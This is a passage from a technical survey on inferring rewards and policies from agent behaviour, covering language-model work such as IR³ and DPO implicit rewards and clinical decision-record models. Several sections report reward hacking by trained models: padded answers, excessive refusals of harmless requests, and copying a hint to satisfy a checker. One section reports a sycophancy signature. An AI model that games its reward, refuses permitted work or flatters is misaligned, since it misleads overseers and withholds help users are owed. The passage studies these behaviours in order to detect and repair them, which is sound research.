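| Long answer | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Refusal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The long answer's reward must be 1.39 higher than the short answer's. This reward fits perfectly, but only because it restates the change in the policy. To explain the change, one also has to find out what training favoured about the long answer.

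The formula assumes that training found the best policy for its reward, which isn't always true. Samineni and colleagues examined GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO divides the credit or blame for a response equally among its tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100. They argue that this is the main reason responses grow longer during training. An inferred reward would then include a preference for length, even though the actual reward depended only on correctness.

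### IR³: comparing responses before and after training

*Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. For example, a model might pad its answers because the reward model favours long ones. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to find and repair such behaviour using the model's responses from before and after training, without access to the reward model.

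For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and several from the baseline, the model before training. A new network $R$ scores each response, and the scores give the probability that response $i$ is the trained model's:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

If the trained model's response scores 2 and three baseline responses score 0, the probability is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 3} = \frac{7.39}{10.39} \approx 0.71$$

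If all four scores were equal, the probability would be 0.25. Fitting the network raises this probability across many prompts. The method requires only the texts, because the baseline's probabilities cancel out of the formula. Adding 5 to all four scores leaves the probability at 0.71, so the method can't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores.

To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with five known reward models and tried to recover each one. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.81–0.89, and the two agreed on 84–88% of pairs of responses. The researchers then retrained the baseline with the recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the new model's responses to the original trained model's in 46–49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. In a comparison of methods, imitating the trained model's responses gave a win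 rate of 38.5%.

The recovered reward is still a network that nobody can read. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network, therefore rewrites its last internal layer as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. The reward is a weighted sum of that layer, so it is approximately a weighted sum of the features as well:

$$R(x,y) \approx c + \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y)$$

Here $f_i$ is how active a feature is and $\omega_i$ is how much it adds to the reward. To find the features behind reward hacking, the researchers need about 100 to 500 responses that people have already identified as hacked. They flag a feature if its average contribution to the reward of these responses is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. A feature that normally adds 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would be flagged if it added an average of 0.7 to the reward of the hacked responses.

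For a model that wrote overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features. GPT-4o summarised the texts that most strongly activated each feature, and the summaries fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For a model that refused too often, the method flagged 19 features, such as standard refusals and hedging. But GPT-4o saw only texts from the hacked responses, so a feature named "unnecessary caveats" might also respond to necessary ones.

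The flagged features' total contribution also serves as a detector. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen hacked response scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one:

| Problem | Original reward | Simple rule | IR³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting a flawed reward model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Overlong answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

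Beigi and colleagues also claim a precision above 90%, which is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, where precision averaged over possible thresholds is between 78% and 84%. The need for labelled examples is a bigger limitation, because the method can't find a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed yet.

They tried four repairs. Three train the model further, each with a different corrected reward: one leaves out the flagged features, one subtracts their contribution, and one caps it. The fourth generates 16 responses per prompt, selects the one with the best corrected reward, and fine-tunes the model on the selected responses that pass a filter. In the table, quality is the score from a more reliable reward model, and the gap is how far the flawed reward exceeds that score. InfoRM is an earlier method for preventing reward hacking.

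| Model | Quality | Gap | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Features left out | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Features subtracted | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Features capped | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Best of 16 | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

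These results are better evidence than the correlations that the flagged features are related to the hacking, because subtracting unrelated features should not have reduced it so much. But the features belong to the recovered reward, so the repairs don't show that the language model represents anything like them.

### Recovering a reward for less toxic text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, ran an earlier, smaller version of this experiment. They trained two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward, a single linear layer on top of the frozen base model, to score non-toxic text above toxic text. The loss gave double weight to pairs ranked the wrong way round.

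The recovered rewards classified 84.15% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. Both were slightly more accurate than the classifier that had supplied the original reward. This would help in a toxicity filter, but it counts against them as explanations, because a faithful copy of the original reward would reproduce its mistakes. The fitting data were also sorted into toxic and non-toxic text beforehand, so the experiment couldn't have revealed that the training was about toxicity.

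Training fresh models on the recovered rewards was a more direct test. The smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. The larger model's fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original reward. The close match for the larger model is weak evidence, because the original training had hardly changed its behaviour.

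Joselowitz and colleagues also found that the reward was not uniquely determined. They saved the reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of the saved versions classified about equally well but gave quite different scores. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others mostly gave high scores to harmless text. The researchers see this variation as an advantage because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But it is a problem for someone who wants to know what the model was trained to favour, at least where the versions rank new responses differently.

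Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) deal with this ambiguity in *The Alignment Auditor* by inferring a probability distribution over rewards. They feed in the data in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's distribution. When they trained a model on the average reward after the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, going off topic or breaking off mid-sentence. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity on new prompts about as much as training on the true reward.

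Their method also gives an uncertainty estimate for each response. This estimate had a correlation of 0.989 with the response's distance from the training data, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the method detects unfamiliar inputs. Much of this correlation probably arises because the reward is a weighted sum of features, so the same uncertainty about the weights produces more uncertainty about the reward when the features have extreme values. The distribution over the weights also narrows as data accumulate, even if no weighted sum of these features can express the true reward.

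The approach worked less well for helpfulness. The recovered reward was higher for the preferred response in about 73% of pairs, and a model eight times larger raised this by less than half a percentage point.

### Weighing honesty against kindness

Cognitive scientists also infer values from choices, using models with only a few parameters. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, applied such a model of polite speech to language models. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five. The language model picks one of eight remarks, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The probability of a remark $u$ is

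$$P(u) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,(\omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

The three utilities measure how well the remark conveys the true opinion, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it presents the speaker. The method infers the weights $\omega$. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how consistently the speaker picks the best remark.

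This example uses invented numbers and leaves out self-presentation. Suppose "terrible" has an informational utility of −0.2 and a social utility of 1.2, "not amazing" has −1.2 and 2.4, and $\alpha$ is 4. With weights of 0.6 on information and 0.4 on kindness, "terrible" totals 0.36 and "not amazing" totals 0.24, so a speaker choosing between them says "terrible" 62% of the time. With equal weights, this falls to 40%. Because a small change in the weights visibly changes how often the speaker chooses each phrase, the weights can be estimated from the speaker's choices.

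Another parameter, $\phi$, describes how the speaker wants to come across, from purely kind at 0 to purely informative at 1. Murthy and colleagues fitted the model to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Versions that reasoned before answering had a $\phi$ more than 0.2 higher than versions that didn't. When the prompt asked the models to make the listener feel good, the weight on self-presentation rose, while the weights on information and actual kindness were low. The researchers consider this pattern a signature of sycophancy, but it appeared under instruction, so it doesn't show that the models are sycophantic by default.

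They also followed two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, through training on human or synthetic feedback. Most of the change in the weights happened in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method.

These weights are far easier to read than a list of learned features, but only because the researchers chose the three values in advance. The method returns weights for honesty, kindness and self-presentation even if a language model chooses its remarks in some other way. On held-out data, the fitted parameters had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen ones, which are a weak baseline. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other values may describe language models better.

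### The reward inside the policy

Some training methods never build a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The resulting policy has an *implicit reward*, the same log ratio $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as before, which one can calculate for any fine-tuned model whose probabilities are available. An *explicit* reward model computes the reward by applying a linear layer to the language model's internal representation of the whole response. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using the same data, loss and starting models.

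They found that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words. Suppose the chosen answer to some question is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No", while "Sure" and "Nope" never occur in the training data. Training multiplies the weight of "Yes" by $e$, divides the weight of "No" by $e$, and rescales all four probabilities to add up to 1:

| Answer | Before | After | Implicit reward, $\beta = 1$ |
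| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.33 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 |
| Nope | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.33 |

An implicit reward model gives "Sure" and "Nope" the same reward, although they mean opposite things. An explicit model can score "Sure" much like "Yes" if it represents the two words similarly. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed representations, an implicit reward model ranks unseen tokens no better than chance, while an explicit one can rank them correctly.

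With longer responses, implicit rewards can rank responses less accurately than chance. In one experiment, models were trained to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing, then tested on paraphrases. Explicit rewards ranked every pair correctly, while implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of others that would fit in the same place.

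On larger datasets, the difference depends on what changes. These are the shares of pairs ranked correctly:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | Similar data | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | Similar data | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics data | 99% | 52% |
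| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

Implicit rewards therefore generalise worse to new wordings but not always to new subjects. Razin and colleagues also show that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to produce them, which rules out a common explanation that it generalises worse because it must learn both. They trained implicit and explicit reward models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model was right in 99.3% of cases, slightly more than the explicit one, although it couldn't produce any correct routes.

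An implicit reward can describe a policy accurately even if it is poor at assessing the quality of responses. If training made "Yes" more likely and "Sure" less likely, an implicit reward that ranks "Sure" low describes that change correctly. An explicit reward fitted to the same change, like the one in IR³, might rank both highly, which would suggest that the model had learned to favour agreement in general. The explicit reward is easier to break down into features, but it may describe a more sensible preference than the one the model learned.

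### Predicting responses to new prompts

The log ratios for one prompt do not constrain those for another. An inferred reward can therefore predict responses to new prompts only through features that the prompts share, and several features may explain the same change. For example, if every prompt in the data is a hard question and training made the answers longer, the model may favour either length or completeness.

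A simple question, such as the capital of France, would distinguish the two. Suppose the baseline gives a one-line answer 80% of the time and a padded one 20% of the time. If the reward for length puts the padded answer ahead by 2, with $\beta = 1$, the trained model should give it with probability

$$\frac{0.2\,e^2}{0.2\,e^2 + 0.8} \approx 0.65$$

If the reward is for completeness and both answers are complete, the probability should stay at 0.20. Sampling the trained model a few dozen times would show which prediction is better.

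Inferred rewards and preferences have mostly passed tests close to the original task. Bou and colleagues' toxicity results held on new prompts. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) trained an open model to have two known levels of risk aversion and recovered both from choices the model had not seen in training. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), inferred preferences predicted held-out choices better than the preferences the researchers had intended the models to have.

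Larger changes are harder to handle. Razin and colleagues' explicit rewards, trained on mathematics, did no better than chance on chat and code. They learned from labelled preferences, but like the recovered toxicity rewards, they use a linear layer on a language model's representations. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a related failure. Utilities fitted to seven language models' choices between pairs of outcomes predicted 94.4% of held-out choices of the same kind, but those preferences did not carry over as incentives in other tasks.

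Even the true reward may not be enough to predict behaviour, because behaviour can also depend on the baseline. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the checker looks only at the last pair. The model can earn the full reward by working out the answer or by copying a hint. If the baseline solves the task 30% of the time and copies the hint 10% of the time, the best policy keeps this ratio because both methods earn the same reward. A model trained until it almost always earned the reward would then still copy the hint about a quarter of the time.

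## Inferring a policy from recorded decisions alone

Sometimes the only information available about an agent is a record of its past decisions. This is often true of people, such as doctors whose choices are recorded only in hospital files. We then can't test an explanation by giving the agent a new input, as anyone with access to a language model can do by trying a new prompt. We also can't use projection with DAgger, which needs an agent to query.

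A recording of the corridor agent never shows the agent in cell 3 or cell 4 without the key. Each of these states allows two moves, so four policies fit the recording. A learner biased toward small trees returns "right with the key, left without it", which assigns "left" to both states. That may be correct, but it comes from that bias, and more recordings from the same starting cell wouldn't confirm it.

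A record also contains less about each decision than one can get by querying the agent. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) points out that a demonstration gives only the action the expert chose, while a network can supply a probability for every action. Some records omit the actions. In the corridor, one can infer them from the changes in position. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) also infers actions from changes, using records of children on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. The files don't show when a clinician intervened, so the researchers count a change in a control variable as an action if it exceeds a threshold set by physicians.

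The record may also omit something the agent relied on. *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (2020) fitted decision trees to the behaviour of two hand-written policies and found that a plausible but wrong description of the state severely limited how well the trees could copy the policies.

### Beliefs and decision boundaries

A doctor can't observe most diseases directly and has to judge them from a series of tests. Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining by Imitating*, model this process with INTERPOLE, a method that first appeared in 2021. It assumes that the doctor holds a *belief* $b_t$, which gives each disease state a probability, and updates it after every visit:

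$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \sum_s b_t(s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, O(z_t \mid a_t, s')$$

$T$ is how likely the doctor thinks each change of state is after action $a_t$, and $O$ is how likely the doctor thinks the test result $z_t$ is in each state. Every action also has a point $\mu_a$ in the space of beliefs, and the doctor tends to take the action whose point is nearest:

$$\pi(a \mid b) \propto e^{-\eta \lVert b - \mu_a \rVert^2}$$

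The line halfway between two points is a decision boundary, and a larger $\eta$ makes the switch between actions sharper. INTERPOLE estimates all these quantities together from the recorded actions and test results.

$T$ and $O$ describe what the doctor believes, which may be wrong. Suppose a doctor starts out undecided and declares a patient healthy after two negative tests. Healthy patients test negative 90% of the time. The doctor thinks ill patients test negative 20% of the time, but the real figure is 40%. After two negative tests, the patient is 95% likely to be healthy by the doctor's figures but only 84% likely by the real ones. An explainer who used the real figures would therefore underestimate how much certainty the doctor requires. In a simulation of this kind, INTERPOLE recovered the doctor's threshold of about 90%. A method that first estimated the true error rates put it at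 about 70%, even though its model stopped testing at the same point.

The real data covered 1,737 patients from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, with visits every six months. The decision was whether to order an MRI scan. In 6.5% of patients, a late scan was followed immediately by near-certainty that the patient had deteriorated, which suggests a late diagnosis. About 19% of the scans may have been unnecessary, because no result would have changed the belief much. All nine clinicians whom Hüyük and colleagues consulted preferred the sequence of beliefs to the raw history, and seven preferred decision boundaries to a reward function.

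These audit figures depend on how well the model describes the doctors' decisions, and it predicts those decisions poorly. Given one visit with a scan and one without, it assigns a higher probability of a scan to the first 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A recurrent network reached only 61%, so the records may lack much of the information the doctors used, including good reasons for scans that look late.

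### Trees that use the patient's history

*POETREE* (2022), by Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, uses a soft decision tree to show which observations lead to which action, which INTERPOLE doesn't show directly. The leaf that a patient reaches gives the probability of each action, a prediction of the next observations, and a list of numbers that summarises the history. The tree takes this summary as an input at the next visit, so the same test result can lead to a different action later. The tree starts with one split and grows wherever another split improves its predictions on held-out data.

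Pace and colleagues tested the method on 1,625 patients from the Alzheimer's data, on antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 intensive-care patients, and on simulated patients. In the simulation, the doctor treats anyone with a positive result in the last three tests. Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand each model. The other columns use the same measure of accuracy as above, where 0.5 is guessing:

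| Model | Rating out of 10 | MRI scans | Antibiotics | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree without history | 9.3 | 0.53 | 0.50 | – |
| Recurrent network | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| INTERPOLE | 7.3 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

The clinicians found the tree without history easiest to understand, but it predicts antibiotics no better than chance. INTERPOLE does worse than chance on the scans here, although Hüyük and colleagues measured 0.60 on a similar set of patients.

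POETREE's tree stops ordering scans once the diagnosis is clear, much as a published guideline recommends. By its standard, doctors investigated 6.7% of patients late. INTERPOLE gives a similar figure, 6.5%, but the agreement is weak evidence because neither model predicts scans well.

### Separating the decision to switch

Patients with a chronic illness usually stay on the same drug, so a decision tree fitted to their treatment relies mostly on the previous prescription. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) therefore use one tree to predict whether a patient switches treatment and another to predict which treatment a patient who switches will get. If the first tree gives a 20% chance of switching and the second gives a 60% chance that a patient who switches gets a particular drug, the overall chance of switching to that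 drug is 12%. A third tree predicts the first prescription.

For 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, these trees scored 0.95 on the accuracy measure, compared with 0.92 for a recurrent network. For sepsis, where doctors adjust doses continuously, the trees scored 0.87 and the network 0.88.

Matsson and colleagues also estimated how patients would fare if every doctor made the most common choice, by giving more weight to recorded patients whose treatment matched that policy. The sepsis results show how badly such estimates can fail when few patients match. With survival scored as 100 and death as −100, actual practice averaged 71.6, while the estimate for choosing treatments at random was 97.9, based on the equivalent of 1.6 patients. The estimate for the most common choice was 74.1, based on the equivalent of 64 patients.

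### Explaining a decision by similar cases

An explanation can also consist of past cases. In *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023) train a network to turn each recorded situation and action into a list of numbers. They then express a new decision as a weighted average of a few recorded ones and show the reader those cases and their weights. If no weighted average reproduces the new decision exactly, the distance to the closest one measures how far the method is extrapolating.

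The same calculation works on the corridor's states, with the cell number as one coordinate and the key as another, 0 or 1. All seven recorded states have a distance of zero. These are the two missing ones:

| State | Weight of "cell 2, no key" (left) | Weight of "cell 4, key" (right) | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell 3, no key | 60% | 40% | 0.45 |
| Cell 4, no key | 20% | 80% | 0.89 |

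Based on the weights, the agent would turn left in cell 3 but push against the locked door in cell 4. The prediction for cell 4 is wrong if the agent follows the best policy, and the larger distance is a reason not to trust that prediction.

Sun and colleagues' main method uses recorded outcomes to choose the best action, so it produces a new controller instead of explaining the old one. In a pendulum task, it scored −1.25 when it discarded the half of the possible actions with the largest distances, and −853 when it discarded none. A second version leaves out the outcomes and predicts what the recorded doctors did. In the records of more than 6,000 hospital patients, it predicted whether doctors used oxygen therapy about as accurately as a neural network did. When the supporting cases include both choices, the reader can see that the prediction is risky.

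### Guessing the program behind a routine

Many routines fit into a short program, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, have a language model write many Python programs that might explain an agent's recent moves. Their method, ROTE, gives each program a weight:

$$P(\text{program} \mid \text{record}) \propto P(\text{program}) \prod_t P(a_t \mid o_t, \text{program})$$

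Here $o_t$ is what the agent observed. The action that the program predicts has probability $1 - \epsilon$, and the other actions share $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, "right with the key, left without it" gives the seven corridor moves a probability of $0.9^7$, or 0.48. "Always right" gives them 0.006. But a program that goes right in cells 3 and 4 without the key also gives them 0.48, and only a preference for shorter programs ranks it lower.

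In a grid world with coloured blocks, ROTE predicted the moves of ten hand-written programs better than a neural imitator, a method that infers goals and beliefs, and a language model asked directly. It also predicted people's next moves about as well as other people did. It was better than people at predicting repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, and worse on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The test with people favoured modelling behaviour as programs, because the participants were acting out the same ten programs. After watching a programmed agent for 20 steps, ROTE could also predict its moves in a new layout, though less accurately.

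### Finding the agent first

All these methods start with a record that already identifies the agent. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) try to infer a policy from a stream of images with no agent marked and no actions listed. This is hard because almost any movement could be interpreted as deliberate. For example, one could describe a falling apple as an agent that wants to be on the floor.

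Their solution is to use one trained agent as a template for others:

1. Train an agent on an unrelated game. It learns to turn an image into an internal state, to predict the next state after each action, and to estimate action values.
2. Copy these networks into a new system and show it images of another agent at work.
3. For each possible action, predict the next state. Mix the predictions according to how much the supposed agent would value each action, and compare the mixture with what happened.
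4. Adjust the networks to reduce the mismatch, with penalties for moving far from the original weights and for spreading the probability over many actions.

The mixture in step 3 is

$$p^*(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = \sum_a P(a)\, q(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)$$

where $P(a)$ is a softmax of the action values and $q$ is the predicted next state.

In the test, the template agent had learned to collect three pieces of food on a 15 × 15 grid. The observed agent had learned to reach the lower-left edge, and a decoy moved at random. After 35 episodes, the system played the edge game, on average over five runs, far better than a random walker and almost as well as the observed agent.

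Kuhn and colleagues conclude that the system implicitly distinguished the agent from the decoy. This is plausible, since copying the decoy wouldn't earn much reward. But they measured only the reward, which doesn't show that the system recovered the agent's policy. The result is also a set of neural networks, which someone would still have to make readable. Kuhn and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with several real agents at once, with hidden information, or with a template that differs more from the observed agent.

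### When people do the inferring

People also infer how an agent works by watching it, so one way to explain an agent is to choose which of its behavior to show them. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) does this for a simulated self-driving car whose reward weighs features such as distance to other cars and hard acceleration. The algorithm picks scenes from a set of 21,216 highway scenes that should lead a viewer to infer the correct weights.

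Which scenes to show depends on how the viewer reasons. A perfect reasoner can rule out every wrong reward from a single scene, because each would produce a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried five models of a less exact viewer. They showed the chosen scenes to 191 people, then asked them to pick which of four options matched the car's driving in each of six new scenes.

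The best model assumed that viewers reject a reward only if its ideal path looks clearly different from the one they saw. The scenes it chose worked better than the single scene chosen for a perfect reasoner ($p = 0.025$), but not significantly better than eight random scenes ($p = 0.23$). Viewers who had seen the car merge in front of others, but never behind them, tended to assume that it always merged in front. Adding examples of each manoeuvre made the chosen scenes barely significantly better than random ones ($p = 0.049$, uncorrected for multiple tests). Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly learn the policy directly instead of inferring a reward.

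Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues tested this possibility in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019). They made one kind of summary for viewers who infer a reward and another for viewers who compare a new state with similar ones. Each of 147 participants saw one summary and predicted nine further actions of an agent that either chose HIV drugs or moved across coloured tiles.

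| | HIV drugs | Coloured tiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy with similarity summary | 45% | 38% |
| Accuracy with reward summary | 33% | 37% |
| Accuracy of guessing | 25% | 20% |
| Participants who described comparing states | 78% | 15% |
| Participants who described inferring a reward | One person | 27% |

Matching the summary to people's reasoning therefore helped with the drugs, where nearly everyone reasoned the same way. With the tiles, the type of summary made no difference, but accuracy varied with how people reasoned. Participants who described inferring a reward got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who compared states. These groups had only 20 and 11 members, and because people chose their own approach, the first group may simply have been more attentive.

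### When a policy is a better answer than a reward

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe imitation as learning how an expert acts and inverse reinforcement learning as learning why. If the behaviour is habitual, there may be no useful reason to find. Jha and colleagues point out that one can predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing without knowing where they are going. An inferred reward can also mislead, as it would in the mirrored corridor if the agent had merely learned to go left without the key and right with it.

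Inferring a policy is also safer than inferring a reward when the agent is far from optimal in unknown ways, because inferring a reward requires a model of the agent's mistakes. INTERPOLE can describe a doctor who misjudges a test without assuming that the resulting decisions are optimal for any reward.

Inconsistent behaviour makes it harder to infer either a reward or a policy. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that clinicians' intent changes as a patient's condition develops, so one file may contain several ways of deciding. Under a single fixed reward, some of these changes have to count as mistakes, but a policy that uses history can include them. A policy fitted to many doctors' files may still not describe any one doctor. If a leaf of a decision tree gives a drug a probability of 60%, each doctor may choose it 60% of the time, or 60% of the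 doctors may always choose it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which doctor made each decision.

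## Which form answers which question

The choice among the three forms depends partly on what someone wants to know and partly on what the explainer has to work with. A company can query its own network as often as it likes, while a hospital may have only records.

| | Projection | Rule induction | Inference from behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | Ideally a live agent to query | Recorded decisions; a live agent helps | Recorded behaviour |
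| Prior knowledge needed | A function class and readable features | Predicates, background knowledge, limits on the form of the rules | For a reward: a model of the environment and of the agent's mistakes. For a policy: the right description of the state |
| What it returns | A tree, program, formula or state machine | Rules about named objects and relations | A reward, a list of constraints or a policy |
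| How to check it | Measure fidelity, then run the model and measure its return | Compare with new decisions, then test in new layouts | Predict new behaviour, ideally in a changed environment |
| Changed environments | Fails if the tests use positions, often works if they use relations | Works if the agent responds to the same relations | A reward carries over if the agent plans for it |
| Typical failure | Matches most actions but misses the ones that matter | Names a condition that the agent doesn't respond to | Fits the behaviour perfectly with the wrong aim |

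### What will the agent do in this state?

If the agent is available, the quickest way to find out what it does in a given state is to run it in that state. People need an explanation only if they have to predict the agent's action without running it, or want to know which features determine the action.

A small fitted tree or program is best for predicting what the agent will do in a given state, because the reader works through a few tests and gets one definite action. Rules can work equally well, but some sets of rules permit several actions in the same state, as in Pac-Man, and others leave many moves unexplained, as in the warehouse.

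An inferred reward is the least convenient form for predicting the agent's next step, because the reader has to plan a whole route to find it. The prediction is also wrong if the agent doesn't plan as well as the reader.

### Can it ever do a forbidden thing?

A record without violations doesn't prove that an agent will never commit one. If an agent has made 10,000 independent decisions without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), or about one in 3,300 decisions.

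An inferred reward can't settle it either, because the usual behavioural models give every action a nonzero probability. If a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 10$ has two actions and the forbidden one lowers the return by 1, the agent takes the forbidden action about 0.0045% of the time, or four or five times in 100,000 such decisions.

Showing that an agent will never take a forbidden action requires a proof, and a computer can check trees, programs and rules exhaustively. But a proof about a fitted tree covers the original network only if the two agree in every state the tree can reach. The tree is therefore the best choice if it will replace the network. If the network stays in use, it is safer to verify the network itself or to block forbidden actions from outside. Predicates help in either case because they make the prohibition easier to state. For example, "never enter a junction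 on red" covers every junction, while a condition on coordinates has to list them all.

### What will it do in a new environment?

The three forms can lead to different predictions here. The corridor agent has three explanations, which are the tree "right with the key, left without it", the two rules about moving toward the key and then the door, and a reward of 1 for entering the cell behind the door.

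| Change | Tree | Rules | Reward, if the agent plans for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mirror the corridor | Stuck at the door | Fetches the key, seven moves | Fetches the key, seven moves |
| Unlock the door | Fetches the key, seven moves | Fetches the key, seven moves | Goes straight there, three moves |

All three fit the original recordings, but running the agent in both changed corridors would show which one predicts it best.

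In principle, an inferred reward carries over furthest to new environments, because one can work out the best behaviour for it in any of them. But a trained network doesn't usually recalculate its behaviour when the environment changes. The robot that crawled with a reward from AIRL, for example, first had to learn a new policy. An inferred reward is therefore the best guide to an agent that plans or will train again in the new environment.

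For a network with fixed weights, the best form depends on what the network responds to. If its inputs describe relations, such as the direction of the key, rules about objects are a good first guess, and so is a tree that uses the same features. If its inputs are coordinates, the tree's prediction that the agent will get stuck may well be right. Rules lose this advantage on tasks without objects, such as cart-pole.

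### What is it after?

Only inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is aiming for. More than one aim always fits the agent's behavior, though, and an agent that acts out of habit may have no aim that holds in other situations.

It therefore helps to read an inferred reward alongside a tree or rules. In Pong, a reward for winning points would fit the agent's good play, but it took a tree to show that the agent was following the opponent's paddle.

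### Inferring what an agent avoids

An aim often comes with limits. A driver wants to reach a destination but also stops at red lights. Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, a doctoral dissertation at Ghent University, combines inverse reinforcement learning with logic programming to infer such limits. The first finds what the demonstrators avoid, and the second states it as rules:

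1. Work out what an agent would do if it had the demonstrators' destinations but knew none of their rules.
2. Find the action that this agent would take most often but that never occurs in the demonstrations. Mark it as forbidden in that state.
3. Give the rule learner ILASP the demonstrations as positive examples and the forbidden actions as negative ones. It searches for general rules that exclude only the negative examples.
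4. Forbid everything that the rules exclude, and repeat.

The choice in step 2 follows from the maximum-entropy model. If $C$ is the set of forbidden actions, each permitted route $\tau$ has the probability

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(C)}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the reward of the route and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted routes. Forbidding an action that no demonstrator took makes $Z(C)$ smaller and leaves $e^{R(\tau)}$ unchanged for the demonstrated routes, so these become more probable. The gain is largest for the action that accounts for the most probability.

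At a simulated junction with traffic lights, the method produced 13 rules, four of which require cars to stop at red. Baert then trained new agents that could not take any action the rules excluded, and these agents never broke a traffic rule during training. The measured probability of a violation was 0.25 for agents that had only the list of forbidden actions and 0.32 for unrestricted agents. The list bans only specific actions in specific states, while a rule also covers similar states that the search hasn't reached. The rules also worked at a new junction after the predicates were redefined for its layout.

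The method needs hand-made predicates and enough demonstrations. Baert points out that if every recorded car happened to arrive at a green light, the method could conclude that cars must never stand in front of a red light. The same problem can occur in the corridor. Suppose the door is open but the agent may not go through it without the key. An agent that didn't know this rule would go right from cells 2, 3 and 4 without the key, but the demonstrator never does so from any of them. The method could therefore forbid the first step to the right, although only the last one breaks the rule.

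The agents' perfect record also comes from enforcement. The rules describe what the demonstrators avoided but don't prove that the demonstrators would always avoid it.

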